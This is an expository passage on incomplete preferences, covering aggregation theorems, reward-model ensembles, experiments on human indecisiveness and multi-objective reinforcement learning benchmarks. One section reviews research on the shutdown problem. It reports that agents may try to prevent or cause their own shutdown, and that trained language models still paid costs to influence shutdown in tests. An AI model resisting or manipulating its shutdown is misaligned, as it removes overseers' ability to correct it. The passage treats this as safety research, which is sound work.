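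The problem arises even if the car never chooses at random, because any manoeuvre whose result depends on what other drivers do is a lottery. The planner needs a rule for comparing such a manoeuvre with a safer one.

### Harsanyi's theorem with sets of utilities

Harsanyi's theorem combines complete rankings into one weighted sum. Danan and colleagues instead give each member of a society, and the society itself, a multi-utility representation, which is a set of utility functions. If the society counts an option as at least as good as another whenever every member does, then, subject to a technical condition, each function in the society's set is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set, with nonnegative weights. If the society only has to be indifferent whenever all its members are, a member may contribute two different functions, one with a positive weight and the other with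 a negative weight.

A society can have incomplete preferences even when each of its members has complete ones. At the junction, safety and progress each rank all the manoeuvres, and the incompleteness comes entirely from the range of weights used to combine them. Conversely, a society whose members all have incomplete preferences can have complete ones if it uses a single function for each member and a single list of weights. The theorem allows this but doesn't specify how to choose the functions and weights, and whoever chooses them settles comparisons that the members left open.

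A range of weights does not always fully describe the society's preferences. In one example, a society has two members, and the second has two utility functions. The society gives the members weights of 3/4 and 1/4 when it uses one of these functions, and 1/4 and 3/4 when it uses the other. It never uses either function with the other pair of weights. A designer who asked separately about people's utilities and about the weights between people would miss this link.

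Danan and colleagues give two reasons for wanting such a theorem. People may be unable to rank some options, or they may have complete preferences that an observer only partly knows, and the same mathematics covers both cases.

### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang proposes building an AI agent this way, starting from a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. On their theory, two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare the permissible rankings to the members of a jury. Wang's agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights. Machine-learning ensembles usually combine their members' outputs by voting or averaging, but this one would require unanimity. If all the models score the same option higher, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If their rankings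 differ, the agent treats the choice as hard.

The proposal is conceptual, and Wang says he does not test whether it is feasible. He expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive than a single model, which is likely if every reward model is a separate neural network. An ensemble of weighted sums adds very little computation if the planner has already calculated the scores. Two models, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, are enough to check the whole range, because if both rank a pair of options the same way, every weight between them gives that ranking too.

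A designer would need the models to compare every pair of options. If each model returned only its top-scoring option, C would be lost even though it is also acceptable, since one model would return B and the other A. Ties are also difficult to represent. With two objectives, models at 0.3 and 0.7 can both score two options equally only if the options have identical scores on both objectives. A passenger who is indifferent between A and B must have a weight of exactly 0.5, and then she ranks every other pair as well. Weighted sums can therefore describe someone who finds some pairs of different manoeuvres equally good and others incomparable only when there are three or more objectives.

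Wang distinguishes his ensemble in two ways from robust optimisation, a method for choosing well when some numbers in a problem are uncertain. Robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights, while the ensemble uses a set of separate, precise ones. Robust optimisation also assumes that a correct weight vector exists but is unknown, while the ensemble assumes that there is none. The first difference hardly matters for weighted sums, because the two ends of the range determine the result of every comparison.

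A more important difference is how each method uses the weights. A common form of robust optimisation scores each option by its lowest total over the range of weights and picks the option with the highest score. The scores are 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, so it picks C, even though C does not have the highest total at any weight in the range. This is sensible for someone who wants a guarantee, but each score is a single number, so the method ranks every pair of options. It ranks A+ above B, by 3.15 to 3, and so fails the small-improvement test that the ensemble passes.

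### How wide the range should be

Someone has to choose the range of weights, and its ends are as hard to justify as a single weight. Suppose A's safety score could vary. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, A beats B only if that score is above 23.3, and B beats A only if it is below 4.3. If the designer narrows the range to 0.45 to 0.55, the limits become 12.2 and 8.2. It is hard to believe that a passenger's preferences have such sharp limits. This is a version of Broome's objection that incomparability should have blurred edges.

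A wide range of weights also leaves many choices undecided. Suppose the scores of two options on each objective are independent draws from the same bell curve. With two objectives, a Pareto comparison leaves half of pairs unranked. Weights from 0.3 to 0.7 leave about 24 per cent unranked, and weights from 0.45 to 0.55 about 6 per cent. The unranked share under a Pareto comparison grows quickly with the number of objectives. With five, the number in Wang's description of a car's planner, it is about 94 per cent, so nearly all pairs can be ranked only by limiting the weights.

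If the range of weights is too wide, the system reports choices as hard when the passenger finds them easy, and she will notice. She gets no such warning when the range is too narrow and the system imposes rankings she does not share. Where asking her is easy, a designer should therefore err towards a wide range.

### What to do when the weights disagree

Wang lists three ways for an agent to handle a choice it has identified as hard: refer it to a human, pick at random, or (if the technology ever allows it) revise its own objectives until it has a preference. The agent could also keep to a default. Lederman notes that economists have used incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with the status quo.

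But choosing a default can amount to choosing a weight. If the car waits at the junction whenever the models disagree, it leaves only for a manoeuvre that beats waiting at every weight in the range. Waiting is the safest option, so a manoeuvre that beats it at a safety weight of 0.7, the highest in the range, also beats it at every lower weight. When the car compares waiting with any one alternative, it therefore behaves just like a car with a fixed safety weight of 0.7.

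Picking at random avoids this bias, is fast and takes little computation. Wang worries that it weakens accountability, because it breaks the causal link between the agent's internal state and its action. If AI agents should answer for their choices, which he reports most philosophers doubt, picking at random partly relieves them of that responsibility. An agent that picks at random repeatedly also needs a rule like Thornley's or Petersen's to avoid trading down to a worse option.

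Referring the choice to a human helps only if she can do something other than pick arbitrarily. She may find the options incomparable too, and if the system demands an answer, she might give a different one next time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a robot that learns from her choices. In the kind of model they use, a robot has less reason to defer to someone if it is confident about what she wants and considers her irrational. They conclude that the robot must be able to represent its uncertainty and her incomplete preferences. Otherwise, deferring to her now could give the robot reason to defer to her less later.

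### Training agents to lack preferences

Elliott Thornley and several co-authors have tried to produce agents that themselves lack certain preferences, so that they do not resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents the result that motivates this work. Thornley assumes, among other things, that an agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which options are available, and that it plans by backward reasoning. Under these assumptions, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on, and will try to cause shutdown if it expects to do more good by being off.

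The proposed remedy is to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is switched off. The agent should still prefer doing its task well to doing it badly in the time it has. But it should have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, and so no reason to give anything up to change when it is switched off.

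Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, try to train agents to have incomplete preferences using an ordinary scalar reward. They group short training episodes into longer series and reduce the reward each time the agent repeats a trajectory length within a series. The agent cannot tell the episodes in a series apart, so it cannot plan to alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do the task as well as possible for that length.

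A simplified version shows why. Suppose a series has two episodes, doing the task well earns 1 at either length, and repeating a length halves the second reward. An agent that always picks the same length earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An agent that tosses a coin each time repeats a length half the time, so its expected total is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. This training signal is complete, since it gives every policy an expected total, even though the behaviour it rewards seems to show a lack of preference.

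The reward has to be designed carefully. If the long trajectory earned 1.1 in this example, the best policy would choose it 57 per cent of the time, and if it earned 2, the policy would always choose it. The shift from 50 to 57 per cent also raises the question of whether the agent lacks a preference. Thornley and his co-authors define preference by behaviour, so an agent that chooses at random between two lengths lacks a preference between them. By that standard, this agent passes the small-improvement test. But random choice alone cannot distinguish incomparability from indifference or uncertainty, as Wang argues about policy entropy. Testing whether an agent will give up reward to influence its own shutdown is more informative.

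*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reports the first experiments, in which simple agents moving around small grids learned both to pursue their goals effectively and to choose at random between trajectory lengths. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to agents controlled by neural networks and to two language models that are small by current standards, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neural-network agents scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm.

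The researchers then put the language models in a situation unlike their training, where they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown is the likeliest option | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

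The second row looks much better than the first, but a model that influenced shutdown with a probability of 0.3 on every prompt could score zero on it. Training has almost removed the problem for a system that always takes its most likely option, but a system that samples its actions at random, as language models often do, would still give something up to influence its shutdown about a quarter of the time. The researchers describe the results as early evidence, which seems right, because the training clearly changed behaviour outside the situations it covered but did not produce agents that reliably lack the preference.

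Benavoli and colleagues think the shutdown problem requires giving up continuity rather than completeness. They give the instruction to shut down strict priority over every other task, so no gain on a task, however large, can justify ignoring the instruction. These preferences are lexicographic, so a designer would have to replace the single number with a list of utilities and compare lists one entry at a time, in order of priority.

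## Experiments on whether people's preferences are complete

It is difficult to test whether ordinary people have incomplete preferences, because people who cannot rank two options still end up with one of them. A passenger at the junction who presses the button for manoeuvre A may prefer A to B. But she might also press A just to get moving, because she is indifferent, finds the two incomparable, or is unsure how the other drivers will react. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, notes that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly if one assumes completeness. An experiment that only records choices therefore cannot test that assumption.

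To detect incomplete preferences, experimenters have to offer people an alternative to choosing a single option. They can let people pay to postpone the choice, tick several options, leave the choice to a coin toss, or skip the question. They can also use the small-improvement test, which slightly improves one of two options and checks whether people then prefer it to the other. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) argues that an observer may be able to use this test to tell indifference from indecisiveness. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) explains that, on Eliaz and Ok's definition, two options are equally good only if everything better than one is also better than the other, and the test checks this condition.

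### Incomplete beliefs and incomplete tastes

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) gives the example of someone who cannot choose between two insurance policies. She may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill, or how much risk she is willing to bear. Economists call the first case incomplete beliefs and the second incomplete tastes, a distinction that *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) develops formally. In the general model, a person has a set of probability distributions and a set of utility functions, and one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every combination of distribution and utility function. If there is only one probability distribution, any incompleteness comes from tastes, and the model reduces to a multi-utility representation. If there is only one utility function, any incompleteness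 comes from beliefs.

Karni and Vierø propose separate measures of incompleteness in beliefs and in tastes. To measure beliefs about an event, they compare a bet on the event with lotteries that have the same prizes and known odds. If someone prefers the bet to a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of winning, prefers a lottery with a 50 per cent chance to the bet, and cannot rank the bet against the lotteries in between, her belief incompleteness is 0.2. For tastes, they look for the range of sure amounts that she cannot rank against a lottery with known odds.

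Only incomplete tastes concern the weights on objectives. A range of probabilities can leave two options unranked, as a range of weights can, so incomplete beliefs and incomplete tastes may produce similar data. Better information about the other drivers would narrow the passenger's beliefs, but it would not settle how much progress a unit of safety is worth to her. Karni and Vierø give a medical example in which only tastes are in doubt. One treatment offers 20 more years of life at 70 per cent quality, and another offers 15 years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but a patient who knows these figures may still have no preference.

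### Postponing a choice or ticking several options

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone a choice at a small cost. The options were lotteries and sure amounts of money, and anyone who postponed had to decide in a later session, as Cettolin and Riedl (2015) describe in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*. Someone who prefers one option, or finds the two equally good, has no reason to pay for a delay. Some people paid anyway, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

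This design rules out indifference as the reason for paying, but a person might also pay because she expects to know more about her needs next week. Cettolin and Riedl object that the conclusion assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a preference for keeping options open. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that people may have unstable preferences, enjoy randomising, or find it hard to work out what they want. For example, someone who could rank the options after ten minutes' thought might pay to postpone that thinking.

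*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, compares people who could defer a choice with people who had to choose. Most of those who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by deferring, not by making contradictory choices, and a model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of them better than the standard one. The people who had to choose were less consistent. Some evidence suggests that this gap narrowed during the experiment as they learned what they liked, so part of what looks like incompleteness may be temporary.

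Letting people tick several options gives less information about incomparability. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 50 menus to 138 people in St Andrews. Each menu had two to four pairs of gift cards, and each pair was worth £20. People could tick as many pairs as they liked, and at the end the computer drew one menu for payment. Those who had ticked only some of its pairs now picked one, and lost half of a £2.40 allowance if they had not ticked it before. Those who had ticked every pair received one at random, so ticking everything was a bad idea for anyone who liked one pair less than another.

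People ticked both pairs in 16 per cent of the two-option menus. For 100 of the 138 people, Gerasimou could fit a complete ranking by discarding at most 15 of each person's 50 choices. Doing the same for simulated people who chose at random meant discarding at least 25. Of the 100 people, 83 had at least one tie in their ranking.

Gerasimou interprets the ties as indifference because he assumes that his subjects maximise a utility function. But a student who could not compare a bookshop voucher with a restaurant voucher might also have ticked both. His results show that people often do not pick a single option when they don't have to, but the results cannot show why.

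### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl combined randomising with a version of the small-improvement test. In their main experiment, 55 people in Maastricht, nearly all of them students, chose between two urns that each held 100 balls, each red or black. Drawing a ball of their chosen colour won them €15. They were told the mix in urn A, which changed over 21 questions from 100 winning balls to none in steps of five. The mix in urn B was unknown and stayed the same. Each question also let them answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

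A person with a single estimate of the odds for Urn B should take the random option at most once. If 40 winning balls in Urn A make the urns equally good, then 45 make Urn A better. Anyone who takes the random option in several questions has not responded to an increase of at least 5 percentage points in the chance of winning from Urn A.

Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 people who had made an obviously inferior choice at one end of the list, such as choosing Urn B over a certain €15, and report that including them does not qualitatively change the results. Of the remaining 35, 48 per cent chose the random option at least twice. Most of them did so in consecutive questions, as we would expect if they were undecided over a range.

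They then tested several rival explanations. One was that people treat nearby probabilities, such as 40 and 45 per cent, as practically the same. They used 33 further lotteries to estimate how strongly each participant did this, and only 3 of the 17 repeat randomisers did it strongly enough to explain their choices. Another was that participants chose carelessly. When they replaced Urn B with a sure €7.50 for 50 new participants, 90 per cent of those they analysed took the random option at most once, although this list also contained choices between options of nearly equal appeal.

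A third experiment had 53 new participants and a higher prize of €20 for Urn B. Suppose someone thinks the chance of winning from Urn B is anywhere between 33 and 47 per cent, and values money in proportion to the amount. She is undecided when Urn A has 35, 40 or 45 winning balls if the prizes are equal, but the higher prize moves this range up to between 45 and 60. Participants' random choices also shifted upwards, with significant increases at 55 and 60 winning balls. The average number of random choices rose from 2.1 to 2.6, but the difference was not statistically significant.

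None of these tests excludes a taste for hedging. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may like the coin toss because it limits her exposure to Urn B. Many models of this dislike rule that out by assuming that mixing in a lottery with known odds never changes a ranking, but more general models allow it. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), therefore added an experiment that, as Halevy and colleagues explain, measured how much people would pay to randomise. Someone with complete preferences who deliberately randomises over a whole range should prefer the mixture to either urn and be willing to pay something for it, but someone who cannot compare the urns has no such reason to pay.

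About half of the repeat randomisers behaved as though their preferences were incomplete, about a third as though they had a taste for randomising, and the rest were consistent with both explanations. Incompleteness alone therefore explains the behaviour of roughly a quarter of all participants. This estimate could be slightly too high, since a person with a very weak taste for hedging might also refuse to pay.

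### Separating hedging from incomparability

Halevy and colleagues used logic to try to rule out hedging. They asked 218 people to bet on which of two shapes was larger. Everybody wants to win the prize, so any incompleteness had to come from beliefs. For each bet, participants stated what chance of winning would make a lottery with known odds as good as the bet. They could give a range instead of a single number, and within that range a coin toss would decide between the lottery and the bet. They could also choose one of the two bets directly or mix them in any proportion.

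Suppose someone gives the range 45 to 55 per cent for both bets. If her preferences are complete, her answers mean that a coin toss between the left-hand bet and a lottery with a 54 per cent chance of winning is at least as good for her as the lottery itself. The same is true of the right-hand bet. If her preferences are also transitive and favour hedging, an even mixture of the two coin tosses must be at least as good as the lottery too. This mixture gives her each bet a quarter of the time and the lottery half of the time. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the bets contribute 25 percentage points to her chance of winning and the lottery contributes 27. The total of 52 per cent is worse than 54, so no complete preferences of this kind can explain her answers. The test that Halevy and colleagues used assumes less than full transitivity, which makes it harder for an answer to fail.

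Participants mixed the two bets in 63 per cent of rounds. Indifference could explain 32 per cent of these rounds, and hedging another 38 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent did not fit any of the complete preferences tested. Halevy and colleagues regard this share as a lower bound on how often incomplete preferences led to mixing, since choices that fit complete preferences may still come from incomplete ones.

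The comparison of squares with rectangles bears most directly on choices with several objectives. Participants identified the larger shape about equally often in one pair of squares (58 per cent) and one pair of rectangles (55 per cent), so the two tasks were about equally difficult. With the squares, they gave exactly 50 per cent for both bets half of the time, as an indifferent person would. With the rectangles, they did so only 18 per cent of the time, and the share who gave a range for at least one bet rose from 32 to 54 per cent. Squares differ in only one length, whereas one rectangle may be taller but narrower than another. The second dimension seems to have made people less likely to see a tie and more likely to be unable to compare the shapes, even though they knew that only area counted.

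### Letting people skip the question

Nielsen and Rigotti let people say that they did not know which option they preferred. More than 1,300 people took part online in several versions of the experiment. In the main version, they compared gambles on a dictionary's word of the day, such as one that paid different amounts depending on whether the word was a verb. They could rank two gambles, call them equally good, or answer "I don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from the answers and paid her according to what the estimate predicted she would choose in a question she never saw. The estimate left out "I don't know" answers, so a person who was unsure had a reason to say so instead of guessing.

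In the main sample, 39 per cent of people skipped at least one comparison by saying they did not know, but skips made up only about 3 per cent of all comparisons, and about 7 per cent among people who ever skipped. People took longest over the questions they skipped, which makes laziness an unlikely explanation, although some may have thought hard and then given up. They also tended to skip when the gambles were relatively far apart, whereas mistakes and near-ties should be most common when two gambles are almost the same.

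Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme does not strictly reward honest answers. They also point out that participants cannot ask for a random mixture, so someone who wants to hedge might skip the question. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that incentives are a concern but think their data show that people answered truthfully.

The same people also made the comparisons without the options to skip or declare a tie, as is common in datasets for reward models. Their choices violated transitivity far more often in this format, and the incompleteness and indifference they had reported could explain about a third of the violations. Between the two formats, 95 per cent of people reversed at least one strict preference, which Nielsen and Rigotti interpret as hidden incompleteness. The 95 per cent figure deserves less weight than the 39 per cent, because a single mistake is enough for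 a person to be counted. The questions with the most reversals were those that other people skipped most often, which fits Nielsen and Rigotti's interpretation, but people also make more mistakes on hard questions.

### What inconsistent choices can show

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky choice again, and that researchers often treat this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. This evidence counts against the three properties together but doesn't show that completeness is the one that fails, because a person may have changed her mind, made a mistake or had intransitive preferences.

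*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment by David Ahn and colleagues in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, with prices that varied from one question to the next. Each security paid out in one of three possible states. One state had a known probability of one third, while the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to two thirds. Without assuming a particular formula, Dembo and colleagues checked whether any utility function that always favours more money could explain all of a person's choices.

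Only 20 people (13 per cent) passed this test exactly, but at least 68 per cent would have passed if it had allowed for wasting up to a tenth of each budget. The results rule out the idea that most people maximise a fixed utility function without error, but they don't show whether incompleteness, intransitivity or carelessness caused the failures. A perfect score wouldn't prove completeness either, because someone who could not compare most of the portfolios but always spent a third of her budget on each security would pass.

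### Whether beliefs or tastes are to blame

Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of the incompleteness they found to tastes. They asked participants how likely the word was to be a verb and whether they were certain of their answer. Of those who were uncertain, 43 per cent had skipped at least one comparison, but so had 36 per cent of those who were certain. When Nielsen and Rigotti told other participants the exact probability, the same share skipped comparisons.

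The Maastricht results suggest that incomplete beliefs, rather than incomplete tastes, explain the repeated randomising, because it nearly disappeared when Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment. Incomplete tastes should have left participants undecided over a range of questions with the sure payment too. A range of 10 percentage points would always have included at least two questions, so most participants must have had a narrower range, worth less than about €1.50 in expected winnings, or chosen one of the options despite being undecided.

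The two findings conflict less than they seem. Nielsen and Rigotti count anyone who skipped once as having incomplete preferences, whereas Cettolin and Riedl ignore a single random choice because an indifferent person could make it. Comparing two gambles may also be harder than comparing one gamble with a fixed sum. Both results are compatible with many people having small gaps in their attitudes to risk. Dembo and colleagues found that people were about as consistent with unknown probabilities as with known ones, so unclear beliefs do not seem to be the main source of inconsistency in general.

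### How common incompleteness is

| Experiment | Behaviour counted | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rigotti, simple gambles | Saying "don't know" at least once | 39% of people |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, complex and ambiguous gambles | Saying "don't know" at least once | 76% of people |
| Cettolin and Riedl, unknown urn | Randomising at least twice | 48% of people |
| Cettolin and Riedl, known odds against sure money | Randomising at least twice | 10% of people |
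| Halevy and colleagues, shapes | At least one round that fits none of the complete preferences tested | 73% of people |
| Halevy and colleagues, shapes | At least three such rounds out of 12 | 42% of people |

These percentages depend heavily on how many questions people answered and how many instances the researchers required. The share of individual choices is a better guide to how often a complete ranking would be wrong. In simple gambles it is about 3 per cent, and Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in such cases. With the shapes, people mixed in ways that neither indifference nor hedging could explain in about 19 per cent of rounds, but incomplete tastes did not cause this. So many people seem to have some incomplete preferences, but these seem to affect fairly few simple choices about money.

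### From lotteries to values

These figures are not necessarily a minimum for choices between values such as safety and fairness. Nielsen and Rigotti do expect more incompleteness elsewhere, and they call their gambles with known odds some of the simplest decisions one can ask people to make. The 76 per cent in the table only partly supports them, since the gambles behind it were more ambiguous as well as more complex, and some of the increase may come from beliefs or confusion.

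The prizes in the lottery experiments are all amounts of money, so a person with incomplete tastes is unsure how much risk to accept, rather than how much of one good to give up for another. Safety and fairness have no common unit like money, which could make them harder to compare. But some people may follow a strict rule, such as never accepting a less safe option in exchange for fairness, and they would have no difficulty ranking the options. The share of people with incomplete preferences over safety and fairness could therefore be higher or lower than in the lottery experiments.

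An older experiment comes closer to the problem of setting weights. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe how Amos Tversky and colleagues asked people to compare two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When 104 people chose between them, 48 per cent took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 12 per cent preferred the complete clean-up.

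In a matching task, people give an exchange rate, which is what a designer needs to set a weight. If the group that did this task and the group that chose between the options were alike, weights based on the matching answers would have predicted the wrong choice for at least 36 per cent of people. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar instability when they asked people to choose between two programmes against an epidemic. People chose differently when the outcomes were described as lives saved instead of deaths, although the numbers were equivalent.

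Cailloux and Destercke treat such reversals as evidence of incompleteness because they define a preference as an attraction that survives irrelevant changes in presentation, and under that definition they are right. But each way of asking might produce its own complete ranking, with more weight on cleanliness in choice tasks and more on cost in matching tasks. The reversals are therefore evidence against a single stable set of weights, but they do not show that people find the programmes incomparable.

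A better test would vary one value in small steps and let people defer the choice. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered an experiment of this kind for lotteries. People can defer some of the choices on a list, which lets the researchers estimate utility as a range. Researchers could apply the same method to the junction by keeping B at (0, 10) and gradually raising A's safety score. The scores at which a passenger started and stopped deferring would show the ends of her range of weights.

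## Experiments on training with fixed weights

Once a designer has chosen the weights, an algorithm must find the behaviour that scores best under them. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing the trade-off the trained system makes with the one the weights describe. The experiments cannot show that anyone prefers this trade-off, because the researchers make up the weights, usually by stepping through a regular grid.

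### Deep Sea Treasure

The standard test is a small computer game called Deep Sea Treasure. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one cell at a time. Ten treasures lie on the sea bed, one in each column, and the more distant ones are worth more. Each step takes one unit of time, and the game ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, call the game quite basic, since it has only 60 reachable cells and four actions. Because the game is so simple, researchers know the exact Pareto front, which consists of the shortest route to each treasure.

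*Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists two common sets of treasure values:

| Steps | Original treasure | Convex version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 15.1 |
| 9 | 16 | 16.1 |
| 13 | 24 | 19.6 |
| 14 | 50 | 20.3 |
| 17 | 74 | 22.4 |
| 19 | 124 | 23.7 |

With the original values, a weighted sum can select only the nearest treasure or the furthest. Each step subtracts r units of treasure from the score, where r is the ratio of the two weights. The nearest treasure then scores 1 − r and the furthest scores 124 − 19r, so they tie when r is about 6.83. At that ratio both score about −5.8, and the best of the other eight, the treasure worth 2, scores −18.5. Lowering r raises the furthest treasure's score the most because it takes the most steps, and raising r reduces the nearest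 treasure's score the least, so none of the other eight has the highest score at any value of r.

If the weights add up to 1, the switch happens at a treasure weight of about 0.13. A designer who tries the eleven treasure weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 therefore gets the nearest treasure twice and the furthest nine times.

In the convex version, every treasure has the highest total for some weights, although the one worth 20.3 only ties with its neighbours. Training with the same eleven weights still finds just six of the ten treasures. MO-Gymnasium, a widely used software library, uses the convex map by default, according to its *Deep Sea Treasure* documentation, and researchers have to select the original one. A good result for a weighted sum may therefore depend on which map the researchers used.

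*On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) drew reinforcement-learning researchers' attention to this limitation and supplied three test problems with known fronts. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* credits that paper with the precise claim, which covers only deterministic policies in the concave parts of a front.

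That restriction matters because of the convexity theorem for randomised policies. A submarine that chooses between the nearest and furthest treasures by coin toss collects an average of 62.5 units in 10 steps, which beats 50 units in 14 steps on both objectives. Whether the average is the right measure depends on the task. Cassimon and colleagues contrast a traffic-light controller, which applies the same policy many times, with a search for the best neural-network design, which runs once.

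### Linear and Chebyshev learners compared

In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé trained agents on the original map with both a weighted sum and Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores an option by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point. They used Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each cell. Their version stores a separate estimate for each objective and applies the weighted sum or Chebyshev formula to these estimates when the agent chooses an action.

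They measured success by hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area covered by all score combinations that the discovered options match or beat, bounded below by a chosen reference point. The weighted sum averaged 762, which is exactly the area for the nearest and furthest treasures alone. Chebyshev scalarisation averaged 938. The complete front would give 1,155 with their reference point, so the Chebyshev agents closed a little under half the gap between the weighted sum and the complete front.

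Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, repeated the comparison with a standard software library and added Pareto Q-learning, which is designed to learn the whole front in one run. They trained the two scalarised methods separately on each of eleven weight vectors and averaged the results over ten trials.

| | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | Reported true front |
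|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.7 | 779.3 | 801.8 | 801.8 |

Training with the weighted sum found the only two treasures it could have found, and missed nearly all the options. Its hypervolume was still 97 per cent of the maximum, whereas the same two treasures gave only 66 per cent in the 2013 experiment. The difference comes from the discounting of later rewards and the choice of reference point, so a high hypervolume is weak evidence that a method offers a good range of trade-offs.

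Pareto Q-learning found nine of the ten options, and those nine make up the entire Pareto front once rewards are discounted. It missed only the treasure worth 24. Shah and Jeewa multiplied rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay, which reduces that treasure's value to 6.78 after 13 steps. The treasure worth 16 is still worth 6.89 after only 9 steps, so the treasure worth 24 is not Pareto-optimal after discounting.

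The Chebyshev result is harder to explain. It seems that the grid of weights was too coarse and that the agents also failed to find the best option for some weights. With the ideal point set as Shah and Jeewa set it, by adding 4 to the best discounted score on each objective, their eleven weights should select five treasures, worth 1, 5, 16, 50 and 124. Besides the nearest and furthest treasures, the agents usually found the one worth 3, and in some runs the one worth 2 or 74. The treasures worth 2, 3 and 74 do not have the best Chebyshev score at any of the eleven weights.

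A likely cause is that the agent reapplies the formula in every cell, counting only future rewards. This is harmless for a weighted sum because the time already taken lowers every remaining option's total by the same amount. Under Chebyshev scalarisation, the time already taken can change which objective has the worst shortfall, and so which option is best. An agent that ignores it may switch plans partway through. Shah and Jeewa also observed that both scalarised methods kept losing solutions they had found earlier in training, and suggest that the formulas favour certain regions of the front.

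The second task, Four-Room, has three objectives, one for each kind of shape that the agent can collect. The weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarisation on this task, with a hypervolume of 71 against 49. According to the table of results, the weighted sum found 12 distinct solutions from 64 weight vectors and Chebyshev scalarisation found 9, although the text gives 14 and 11. By either count, most training runs produced no new solution. Nobody knows the true Pareto front for this task, so the share of it that each method missed is also unknown.

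Chebyshev scalarisation can in principle reach any Pareto-optimal option, so its lower count must be due to the choice of weights or the training. The result therefore does not show that the weighted sum can reach more of the front. A designer who has to use an existing algorithm may still get better results from a formula with a narrower reach if the algorithm can optimise it reliably.

### Learning the whole front

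Pareto Q-learning, described in Van Moffaert and Nowé's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (2014), avoids weights by storing a set of score lists for each action instead of a single estimate. After each move, the agent collects the score lists attainable from the new cell, discards any that another list beats, and uses the rest to update its estimates. It therefore doesn't have to rank treasure against time while it learns.

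An agent that acts on these estimates by picking any undominated action at each step can end up with a dominated result. For example, on the original map, one of the shortest routes to the treasure worth 24 starts by going six cells to the right. From there, the treasure worth 16 is 5 steps away and the one worth 24 is 7 steps away, so neither option dominates the other. But a submarine that now turns back for the 16 will have taken 11 steps in all, when it could have got there in 9.

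Choices that are each permissible add up to a loss, as in the money pump against incomplete preferences. Van Moffaert and Nowé solve the problem by making the agent commit to one score list at the start as its target. After each move, the agent subtracts the reward from its target and looks for an action that can deliver the remainder. In their example, an agent aiming for (2.2, 0.4) receives (0.2, 0) and then looks for (2.0, 0.4). Like Petersen's and Thornley's rules, this method makes later choices depend on earlier ones.

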